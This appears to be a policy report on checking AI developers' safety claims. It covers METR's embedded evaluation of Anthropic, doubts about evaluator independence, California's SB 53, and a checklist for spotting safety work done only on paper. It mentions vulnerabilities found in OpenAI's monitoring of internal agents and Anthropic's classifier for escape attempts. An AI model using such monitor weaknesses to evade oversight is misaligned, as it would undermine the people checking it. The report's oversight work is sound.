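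METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. So when Anthropic says it is moving staff and effort to safety, readers can't use METR's assessment to confirm that computing power has moved too.

### Can an evaluator be independent inside the company?

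On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, and independence, meaning they cannot hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

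Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to give up the audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

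The November assessment answers part of this. In it, METR said that Anthropic's August wording was too reassuring, that the company had hidden most of the best evidence, and that it had dropped a planned check. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A captured evaluator would probably have criticised and disclosed less. Gyges is still right about the power companies have over evaluators, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

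METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to July 21. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the live system, but that METR has not verified the patches. An evaluator should be able to return and test them.

Amodei wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing. A legal right of access would remove the biggest weakness of embedded evaluation, because evaluators could then publish findings the company dislikes without risking removal.

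### Verification under California's law

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53, supports the law's approach but concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Early choices will shape the results, including how detailed companies' frameworks have to be and how officials sort incoming incident reports.

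California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But a state lawyer who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" in the public version of Anthropic's August report could not have known that the private version was less certain. Anthropic also writes the summaries of internal risk that it sends to the state. To verify such a summary, officials would need the full assessment behind it, or an auditor who had read that assessment.

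Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the White House Accord sets an earlier, voluntary deadline. Finding enough independent people to do the audits may be harder than requiring them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' risk summaries, so the state also benefits from such moves. California should still require verifiers to disclose job discussions, as METR did.

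### A checklist for boards, regulators and customers

METR used its own checklist of questions when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Documents are better evidence than answers, because people write answers after they know what the evaluator is worried about.

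| Task | Document to ask for | Sign that it was done | Sign that it was done only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what is required | Compute estimate and list of legal duties | The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | It covers only the first training run |
| Assessing risk | Forecasts and checkpoint results | Some forecasts were wrong, and someone explained why | One assessment, from the week of release |
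| Setting thresholds | Every version of the threshold, with reasons for changes | It predates the test results and refers to a stated level of harm | Words like "severe" with no measure, or a revision after the results |
| Red-teaming | The testers' own report | It states the access, hours, pass mark and failed attempts | It gives only the number of testers |
| Deciding whether to go on | The signed decision record | It contains dissent and a written answer | Unanimous approval after the company had announced a launch date |
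| Stopping | The log of the last stop drill | A measured time, and a fault that staff found and fixed | A policy that describes a switch nobody has tested |
| Restarting | The restart criteria | They predate the incident, and someone outside the team confirmed each one | Work resumes when managers feel "confident" |
| Outside checks | The evaluator's contract and list of redactions | The evaluator chose some questions and could disclose what was missing | The developer chose the questions and edited the findings |

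A board can demand all of these documents, a regulator can get those its powers cover, and a large customer can ask for some of them in its contract. It helps to ask for the file history and note how long the developer takes to reply. A developer can send an existing decision record the same day, so a three-week delay may mean it wrote the record after receiving the request.

Judging only by public documents, Anthropic's record is mixed. The company set its threshold for the pace of AI progress before announcing in November that it had crossed that threshold, and it publishes its changes and the reasons for them. But it narrowed the threshold's definition on July 8, and METR thinks it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. A regulator should ask what Anthropic's own measurements showed when it narrowed the definition.

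Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, but METR found the February assessment inadequately supported and the August one too reassuring. On red-teaming, Anthropic publicly corrected its overstated claim about the tests of a monitoring system. For stopping, it has a classifier for escape attempts, but that is a mechanism rather than a timed drill.

The outside check is the best part of the record, because readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. The weakest part is about restarting training. Anthropic may extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders can't test whether it is satisfied. The first document to request is therefore the list of conditions the next training run has to meet, with the date it was written.
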